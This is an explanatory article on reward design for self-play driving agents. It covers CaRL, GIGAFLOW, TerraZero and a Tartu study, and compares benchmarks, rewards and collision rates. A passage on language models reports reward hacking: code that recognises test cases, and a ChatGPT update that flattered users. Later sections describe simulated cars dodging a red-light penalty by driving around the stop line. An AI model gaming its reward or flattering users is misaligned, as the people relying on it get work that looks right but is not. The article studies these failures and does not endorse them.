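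Each agent practised for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The researchers then tested it in 10,000 new scenes recorded by Waymo, a driverless-taxi company. The agent drove one car while everyone else repeated their recorded movements. Replayed vehicles can't react and may hit the agent's car from behind, so the researchers separately counted the collisions that the agent caused.

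| Training | Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
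| Imitation | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. Using 3 or 30 hours brought no clear further improvement on this measure, since the differences were within the margin of error. With only 10 minutes, total collisions went up. Every agent with an anchor also left the road more often than the agent without one.

The collisions also became less severe. Without human data, 23.3 per cent of them changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, the level above which serious injuries become much more likely. With human data, 2 per cent did.

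The agents without human data also finished scenes faster, in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for agents with an anchor, which kept longer following distances and gave way at junctions. The reward for the agents without human data contained no penalty for time, but discounting mildly favored short travel times. The anchored agents learned a reasonable speed from the recordings, because the reward didn't specify one.

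These figures come from simulation and aren't good enough for a public road. A scene lasts at most 9 seconds, so a rate of 0.6 per cent means at least one at-fault collision per 25 minutes of driving. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent, although some of those collisions were nearly impossible to avoid. The 30 minutes leaves out some of the human contribution, because the maps, starting positions and destinations came from Waymo's recordings too.

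### More human data and more realistic traffic

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had used a similar method with much more human data to create realistic traffic for testing self-driving software. Its reference model was trained on Waymo recordings and had access to the whole scene, while each agent had access only to its surroundings.

The agent's reward at each step was

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

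where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for the agent's action and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the human data. An action with a probability of 50 per cent adds −0.69 to the reward before weighting, and one with a probability of 1 per cent adds −4.6. The agent therefore gets feedback on every action, which also helps with credit assignment. Chang and colleagues added a penalty like the one in the 2026 study for differing from the reference model.

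That penalty mattered most. The extra reward did little by itself, probably because there are often several normal ways to drive, and rewarding the most likely action discourages the others. With the penalty in place, Chang and colleagues could remove the reward for reaching the destination without making the driving less realistic.

In *SPACeR*, more human-like driving came with more collisions. The project page lists a realism score of 0.740 and a collision rate of 2 per cent, compared with 0.693 and 1 per cent for self-play alone. The reference model scored 0.766 for realism and had a collision rate of 6 per cent. *SPACeR* and the study by Cornelisse and colleagues used different simulators and tests, and Cornelisse and colleagues trained for 20 times as many steps, so the two studies' collision rates aren't directly comparable.

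Realism is also an imperfect measure of what people want. In one scene, the simulated car got a low score because it carried straight on along the road, while the recorded driver had turned into a car park. Sensor errors can make a recorded car appear to hit something, and agents that repeat the apparent collision then score higher. Even perfect recordings would show how people drive, including their bad habits, rather than how they would like a car to drive.

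### Checkable answers and open-ended writing

Developers of language models have the same choice of rewards. A program can check a maths answer or run tests on code, and the result works much like a game score. DeepSeek used rewards of this kind for its reasoning model R1 in 2025. It avoided a learned reward for those tasks because it had found that long training runs could lead to reward hacking. Tests have loopholes too, since a model can write code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. No program can check whether an essay is good, so developers use rewards learned from comparisons made by people or, as Yu and colleagues describe, by another language model. They can also have a model grade each answer against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Both methods can favour answers that merely please the judge. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made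 ChatGPT flatter its users, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

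## Simple rewards in large-scale driving simulation

Earlier researchers who tried simple driving rewards mostly gave up on them once they added other traffic, because their agents learned too little. Since 2025, several teams have gone back to rewarding little more than making progress and not crashing, and some of their simulated cars do well on standard tests. The cars practise for months to thousands of years of simulated driving. None of the teams trains on travel time alone, and some of the cars drive badly when other traffic behaves differently than it did in training.

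### What a driving score measures

Each driving benchmark has its own score. Like the makers of an Atari game, its designers decide what earns points and what loses them.

In the CARLA simulator, the *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor below 1 for every mistake. With a typical factor of 0.65, a car that finishes the route but makes two mistakes scores $100 \times 0.65^2$, or about 42. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) estimates the score of a car that handles 84 per cent of hazards on a 10 km route with 90 of them. The car would make about 14 mistakes and average 0.6 points out of 100, even if it always finished the route. A CARLA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length and difficulty of the route.

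The nuPlan benchmark uses 15-second clips that begin from recorded traffic on real streets. Its score is

$$100 \times M \times \frac{5\,S_{\text{gap}} + 5\,S_{\text{progress}} + 4\,S_{\text{speed}} + 2\,S_{\text{comfort}}}{16}$$

The four $S$ terms each lie between 0 and 1 and measure, in order, how well the car avoids coming within moments of a collision, how far it gets, whether it keeps to the speed limit and how smoothly it drives. $M$ is 1 for a clean drive and 0 if the car causes a collision. A car that makes 80 per cent of the expected progress but is otherwise perfect scores 93.75.

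*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) points out that CARLA's designers penalized running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's designers left it out of the score. On nuPlan, an exact replay of the human driver's movements scores only 96.4, partly because people exceed the speed limit.

A good score on the nuPlan benchmark doesn't require much skill at dealing with other drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) notes that PDM-Closed, a program with hand-written rules, scores 92.1 on the usual set of clips. It stays in its lane, considers 15 ways of continuing at different speeds and picks the best one that avoids a collision. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) explains that another benchmark, NAVSIM, tests a car among traffic that doesn't react to it.

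### CaRL's reward for progress

Jaeger and colleagues trained an agent, also called CaRL, that earns points for only one thing, which is progress along a planned route. The reward after each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step. Each $p_{t,i}$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the points when the car commits a lesser fault. $T$ is 1 if the car has just had a collision or run a red light, and 0 otherwise. These faults also end the episode, so the car can't earn the points for the rest of the route.

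| Fault | What happens in CARLA |
|---|---|
| Collision, or running a red light | the episode ends and the car loses 1 point |
| Leaving the road, ignoring a stop sign, straying more than 30 m from the route, or standing still for more than 90 seconds | the episode ends |
| Driving on the pavement or in the oncoming lane | no points while it lasts |
| Driving off-centre, except at junctions | the factor falls from 1 at the centre of the lane to 0 at the marking |
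| Speeding | the factor falls to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit |
| Coming within a second of a predicted collision | half points for the next 50 seconds |
| Harsh acceleration, braking or turning | up to half the points lost for the next 50 seconds |

On the 10 km trip, each of the 6,000 commands in a good drive would earn about 0.017 points, and the whole trip would earn 100. The agent can't get more than 100 by driving in circles, because it can complete each part of the route only once. A clean fifteen-minute trip also earns 100, because the reward formula has no penalty for time. Jaeger and colleagues rely on discounting to make the car hurry. With their discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, progress 30 seconds away counts for only about 5 per cent of its value.

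The reward still fails one of the checks that Knox and colleagues proposed. A car that drives well and crashes halfway gets 49 points, while a parked car gets 0, so driving earns more than staying parked however often the car crashes. A car that crashes 10 metres from the end of a 1 km route loses only 2 points out of 100. Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ small so that a beginner wouldn't lose points by starting to drive. A car that completes the route without a fault gets both the highest return and the highest possible driving score.

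### What changed with a larger mini-batch

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with the one from Roach, an earlier CARLA agent. Roach's reward adds up points for matching a desired speed, position and direction, which hand-written driving rules compute at each step. This gives an agent a lot of guidance early in training, but the agent can also earn points in ways the designers didn't intend. A car standing at a red light has exactly the desired speed, so it collects points for as long as the light stays red. Some agents learned to wait at green lights for the next red. Many later stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light.

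Both agents learned with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that computes each update to the network by averaging over a *mini-batch* of recent steps. A larger mini-batch makes the average less noisy. It also lets researchers use more computers, because many copies of the simulator can generate the steps at the same time. The table shows the average driving score and the spread across five training runs.

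| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, with many terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL, with progress only | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The result with the smaller mini-batch agrees with the older view that simple rewards give an agent too little to learn from. With the larger mini-batch, however, the agents trained on the simple reward did better than the Roach agents. On many routes the Roach agents stood still, which earned them high rewards for position and direction. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that the smoother average from a larger mini-batch makes it harder for an agent to escape a mediocre habit like this.

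Fewer updates may explain part of the collapse more simply. The runs apparently all used 10 million steps, so quadrupling the mini-batch size cut the number of updates to about a quarter. By the end, the Roach agents had begun to accelerate but couldn't yet steer, and they might have improved with more training. With each reward at its better mini-batch size, the scores are 38 and 34, a gap smaller than the spread between the Roach runs. The experiment is better evidence that training with the simple reward benefits from a large mini-batch than that the simple reward is better in general.

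Jaeger and colleagues then increased training to 300 million steps, or about 347 days of driving, with a mini-batch of 16,384. The driving score rose from 31 to 64. It started at 31 instead of 38 mainly because the agent now had a wider but less detailed view of the road, which is harder to learn from. On the same routes, an agent that imitated a rule-based driver scored 62, and the rule-based driver itself, which had advance information about the hazards, scored 73. CaRL had about 85 per cent fewer collisions with vehicles than Roach.

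Roach scored 22 with its original training settings, 42 points below CaRL, but the difference in reward may not explain the whole gap. CaRL also had 30 times as much training and a wider view, and Jaeger and colleagues didn't test the Roach reward under those conditions.

Jaeger and colleagues had to change the simple reward to make it work on nuPlan. A nuPlan clip lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, and after finishing, the car has no more points to lose. The agents therefore drove aggressively to the end of the route and took less care to avoid collisions. To fix this, Jaeger and colleagues gave 60 of the 100 points for getting through the clip without a serious fault and left 40 for progress. Trained with this reward for 500 million steps, CaRL scored 90.6 in traffic that reacts to the car.

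Copying the benchmark's weights into the reward and doubling training to a billion steps raised the agent's score to 93.1, a point above PDM-Closed. But in preliminary tests in CARLA, the same reward made the agent worse, because a stationary car earns the full reward for comfort, keeping to the speed limit and avoiding danger. In nuPlan, the car starts each clip at the human driver's speed, so it can't simply avoid driving.

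### GIGAFLOW and a city full of copies

GIGAFLOW is a simulator that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple to train driving agents by self-play. It runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and a single neural network controls all of them, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Each road user starts at a random place and has to reach a series of points on the map. Jams, merging queues and busy roundabouts form without scripting because many agents are trying to get somewhere on the same roads.

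Self-play gives a Go agent an opponent of its own strength, and it gives a driving agent traffic that improves as the agent does, although most of the other drivers aren't its opponents. The others drive badly at first, but later they merge, give way and turn around when the road is blocked, so the agent meets situations that would rarely arise among beginners.

The reward that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call minimalistic has about eight terms. An agent earns points for reaching its goal and for staying aligned with its lane and near the centre. It loses points for collisions, for running red lights or stop signs, and for acceleration or jerk above a limit.

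GIGAFLOW draws the weights for these terms at random for each agent, so the designers didn't have to settle on one set. Each agent's weights are included in what it observes, and the network learns to drive under any combination of them. An agent with a low weight on red lights may drive through them, and a few agents are even willing to drive against traffic. An agent can't see the weights of the cars around it, so it has to be ready for cars that won't stop. After training, the researchers choose the weights they want the car to use.

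A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Most of that driving is uneventful. On a straight, empty road, the agent's prediction of its return is nearly correct whatever it does, so it learns almost nothing. The training program therefore discards up to 80 per cent of steps and concentrates on those in which an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

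After training, the simulated cars averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. The same network also controlled the other agents around them, so the figure doesn't show how often the cars would crash among people.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the agent on three benchmarks without further training. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed, and beat the best earlier results on CARLA and on Waymax, a simulator that uses recordings from Waymo's cars. In 44,097 Waymax scenes, the agent had 187 collisions. The researchers examined all of them and judged that the agent could have avoided five. Most of the others happened because the benchmark's cars swerved into the agent or because the scene began with a collision.

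The Waymax result has two weaknesses. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised the overall score themselves. Jaeger and colleagues also point out that the public recordings don't include the planned route, so researchers derive it from the path the human driver took. The agent can then infer from the route which lane the driver chose.

### TerraZero's construction sites and jaywalkers

GIGAFLOW trains on altered versions of eight artificial maps, and its stationary obstacles are all vehicles that don't move. TerraZero, which the company Applied Intuition released in July 2026, uses real street maps from several cities and some of CARLA's towns. It adds construction sites, crashed cars, parked cars and jaywalking pedestrians. It also has separate models of how cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians move. Its training doesn't use the human driving in the original recordings.

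Wu and colleagues describe TerraZero as the first fully learned driver to rank first on both the usual nuPlan test and InterPlan, a set of 80 nuPlan scenes made harder by hand. They also report that it learned to drive on the left from maps of places with left-hand traffic, without explicit instruction.

TerraZero simulates up to 2.8 million agent steps a second on eight graphics processors. Wu and colleagues list GIGAFLOW at 530,000, about a fifth of that speed. However, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that GIGAFLOW simulates and learns from 4.4 billion steps an hour, or about 1.2 million a second, which would make TerraZero a little over twice as fast.

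TerraZero's reward penalises breaking the main driving rules and, like GIGAFLOW's, has random weights. Neither reward is simple in the sense of having few terms.

| Reward | What earns points | What loses points or ends the episode | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues | reaching the destination | collisions, leaving the road | fixed |
| Behaviour benchmark, simple | reaching the destination | collisions, leaving the road | fixed |
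| CaRL | progress along the route | six serious faults and five lesser ones | fixed |
| GIGAFLOW | reaching points on the map, good lane position | collisions, red lights, stop signs, harsh driving | random |
| Behaviour benchmark, complex | as for GIGAFLOW, plus moving along the lane | collisions, leaving the road, harsh driving, reversing | fixed |
| Roach | matching a rule-based speed, position and direction | departures from them | fixed |

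CaRL's reward gives points for one thing and penalizes eleven faults, so it is simple mainly by comparison with Roach's. The important difference from Roach is that CaRL, like GIGAFLOW, doesn't need a second driving program to work out what the car should have done.

### Cars that only know their own kind

Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether large-scale self-play produces a driver that can cope with unfamiliar traffic. They trained one agent with a simple reward and another with a complex one, each for 100 billion steps, which took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors. The simple reward gave 1 point for reaching the destination and took away at least half a point for a collision or for leaving the road. The complex reward added terms for comfort, lane position, speed and reversing, and raised the penalty for a crash to at least 3 points.

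They then put each agent into 1,000 difficult scenes, such as crowded junctions and blocked lanes, taken from Waymo's recordings. When the other cars were copies of an agent trained by self-play, the agent with the simple reward caused almost no collisions. When the other cars followed the *Intelligent Driver Model*, a standard set of rules for keeping a distance from the car in front, the agent's collision rate was about ten times as high. More training didn't steadily reduce that rate. The agent with the complex reward had the same problem, and the gap was larger.

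The agent learned to rely on other cars behaving like copies of itself because this was safe throughout training, though neither reward required it. Adding terms for comfort and lane position couldn't remove the habit, since those terms contain no information about how other people drive.

The simple reward also left out part of the goal, as the comfort scores show. On the usual nuPlan clips, a version of the agent trained on nuPlan's maps scored 67, well below PDM-Closed. It made more progress than PDM-Closed but got only 39 out of 100 for comfort, compared with PDM-Closed's 95. On InterPlan, where cautious lane-following often leaves a car stuck, the two scored nearly the same, at 42.1 and 41.7.

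Distelzweig and colleagues got better results by combining PDM-Closed with the learned agent. Their car follows PDM-Closed until every option it considers is unsafe or makes no progress, and then the learned agent takes over. The combination scored 92.5 on the usual clips and 43.2 on InterPlan. In 1,000 ordinary scenes from Waymo's recordings, it did better than either one alone in every kind of traffic.

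| Driver | nuPlan score in reactive traffic |
|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | 93.8 |
| CaRL, reward tuned for nuPlan | 93.1 |
| Learned agent combined with PDM-Closed | 92.5 |
| PDM-Closed, hand-written rules | 92.1 |
| CaRL | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Planner, imitation | 82.7 |
| Self-play agent with the simple reward | 67.2 |

Part of the gap between CaRL and the self-play agent may come from the traffic in training. CaRL trained on nuPlan, where half of its clips had reactive cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model and the rest had replayed recordings. The test used the same kind of reactive cars. In CARLA, CaRL also trained in the towns where Jaeger and colleagues tested it, and on the same seven types of hazard. These results are fair for familiar conditions, but they don't show how CaRL would drive in a new town.

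GIGAFLOW drove well in several kinds of traffic that it hadn't encountered in training. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to its random reward weights, which produce different kinds of driver during training. That is plausible, but GIGAFLOW also trained for ten times as many steps and on different maps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

The variety of training maps also matters. Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents by self-play on different numbers of maps, then tested them among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model.

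| Maps used in training | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% |
| 100 | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% |

Without seeing any human driving, agents improved greatly as the number of maps rose from 10 to 1,000. Beyond 10,000 maps, at-fault collisions no longer fell. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the rate on 100 maps from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent, so human data can make up for some of the missing variety in maps. More practice on the same few roads may only make an agent better at driving on those roads.

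### Stop lines in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed GIGAFLOW's approach to try to train a car for the Estonian city of Tartu. They used a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes and a similar reward with random weights. Their better agent had 57 years of practice, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500, and its network was about a tenth the size.

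It scored 29 on CARLA's public test routes, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. It completed an average of 84 per cent of each route, so most of the lost points came from faults along the way. In Waymax, it collided in 2.2 per cent of scenes, about five times GIGAFLOW's rate.

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations to find their causes. In their simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane leading into a junction, and a car loses points if it touches the line while the line is red. In about 16 per cent of the violations, the car avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line into the junction. This reward hacking is more dangerous than driving straight through the light because the car is also on the wrong side of the road.

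The other 84 per cent were less serious. The car had already crossed the line when the light changed, but CARLA uses a different definition of running a red light from the one the agent had learned, and counts a violation if the car isn't yet fully inside the junction at that moment. As far as Sisask and colleagues could tell, GIGAFLOW's reward for traffic lights was very similar to theirs, and they couldn't explain why its cars hardly ever ran a red light.

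Failures at stop signs were of a different kind, because no part of the reward depended on stopping at one. The map of Tartu doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. Most signs in the city are give-way signs, so the researchers didn't penalise cars for driving over the line. They watched 117 violations in CARLA. In 62 per cent of them, there was nobody the car needed to give way to. In another 24 per cent, the car gave way but stopped in the wrong place. In the other 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

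The cars hadn't learned who has priority either. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in Tartu between a car on a main road and a car facing a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines from the agents changed the outcome in only one encounter. The agents' way of deciding who goes first worked between copies of the same agent, but it was apparently unrelated to the stop lines. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

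More practice might reduce the ordinary collisions, but it wouldn't teach the car to obey a line that the reward ignores. Sisask and colleagues propose a penalty for driving through the junction on a red light, whichever lane the car came from. But they haven't found a general method for deciding whether a car has given way properly, and they suggest using human driving data for such cases.

### Why progress works better than travel time

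None of these experiments shows that a car can learn to drive from travel time, because their rewards differ from travel time in both of the ways that make it a poor reward for steering.

The feedback comes much sooner. CaRL earns points in nearly every step that moves it along the route. In the Tartu study, the car earns 0.25 points at each waypoint, and the waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. The beginner in the earlier example, which stays on the road with probability 0.95 each second, almost never completes a ten-minute trip. But it stays on the road for five seconds in 77 per cent of tries, so it could often reach the first waypoint by luck and start learning from there. A ten-minute trip at the speed limit would bring about 120 such rewards.

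A serious mistake also quickly reduces the agent's reward. When a collision ends the episode, the agent loses the progress it would have made over the next few seconds.

The rewards also cover more of what people want, because all of them penalise crashes in some way. The complex reward in the behaviour benchmark includes a small time penalty, but a car that drove for ten minutes would lose only 0.015 points, compared with at least 3 for a collision. The penalty doesn't apply while the car is standing still, so it doesn't measure travel time.

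A reward that includes safety can still omit other parts of good driving. The self-play agent drove harshly and the Tartu car did not respond to stop signs, and in both cases the designers had left that behavior out of the reward. Plentiful practice in simulation helps an agent find ways to earn the reward it has, including by driving around the end of a stop line.

### Practice paid for with computing

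To learn, the new agents need far more experience than a person does, and they get it from simulators that run much faster than real time.

| Agent | Practice | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL in CARLA | about 1 year | 8 graphics processors, 1 week |
| Tartu, better agent | 57 years | 1 graphics processor, 8 to 10 days |
| Behaviour benchmark | about 317 years | 8 graphics processors, 20 hours |
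| GIGAFLOW | 9,500 years | 8 graphics processors, under 10 days |

In self-play, every simulated car's driving time counts toward the total practice time, so one minute with 100 cars counts as 100 minutes. Jaeger and colleagues question whether experience from many cars in one scene is as useful as the same amount from separate scenes.

GIGAFLOW's entire training run cost less than $8,000, based on Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' figure of under $5 per million km. The run provided about 2.8 million times the 30 hours of practice that a teenager spends learning to drive. That much practice would be impossible on public roads, but it is affordable in a fast simulator. Wu and colleagues say that TerraZero "trades sample efficiency for compute efficiency".

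Sample efficiency can still improve a great deal. One version of CaRL scored 93.1 on nuPlan after a billion training steps, while GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 after a thousand times as many. Jaeger and colleagues estimate that the two needed similar amounts of computing, because GIGAFLOW's simulator is much faster. The agents' tasks also differed. CaRL trained on nuPlan with a reward that matched the benchmark's score, while GIGAFLOW had never seen nuPlan and had learned to drive in many styles at once.

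The simulator gives all of these agents the positions of the road and nearby vehicles, so unlike a real car, they don't have to find them in camera images. Networks that process images are larger and slower to train. Jaeger and colleagues think training for a billion steps with images would be feasible, since simulators for indoor robots already run fast enough. They estimate that training with images at GIGAFLOW's rate of over a million steps a second might take as much computing as training a large language model.

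### From the simulator to the street

Nearly all the evidence for simple rewards at this scale comes from simulation. Waymax and nuPlan use real maps and recorded traffic, but no physical car drives during the test. Kendall and colleagues trained a Renault that drove on a real road, but only a short private one.

Jaeger and colleagues list the move to real cars as future work. They also warn that CaRL's limits on acceleration are so loose that its driving might be uncomfortable for passengers. Chang and colleagues see the difference between self-play driving and human driving as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on the road, since a car that drives unpredictably can't coordinate safely with people.

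Sisask and colleagues intend to put a self-play agent on the streets of Tartu, but they say its collision rate is still too high. Their simulator also shows the agent exactly where every nearby vehicle is, whereas a real car's sensors make errors and can't see through walls. Small physical differences can matter too. Their agents made no useful progress in CARLA until the researchers randomly varied the strength of the steering and acceleration during training, because CARLA's cars respond differently to the same command.

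Plus (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says that it already trains its SuperDrive product with self-play and anchors it in real driving data. This is the company's own account, and it does not include a measurement of how safely the trucks drive. The learned planner suggests several paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck commits to one, so even a good safety record would not show how well the planner drives by itself.
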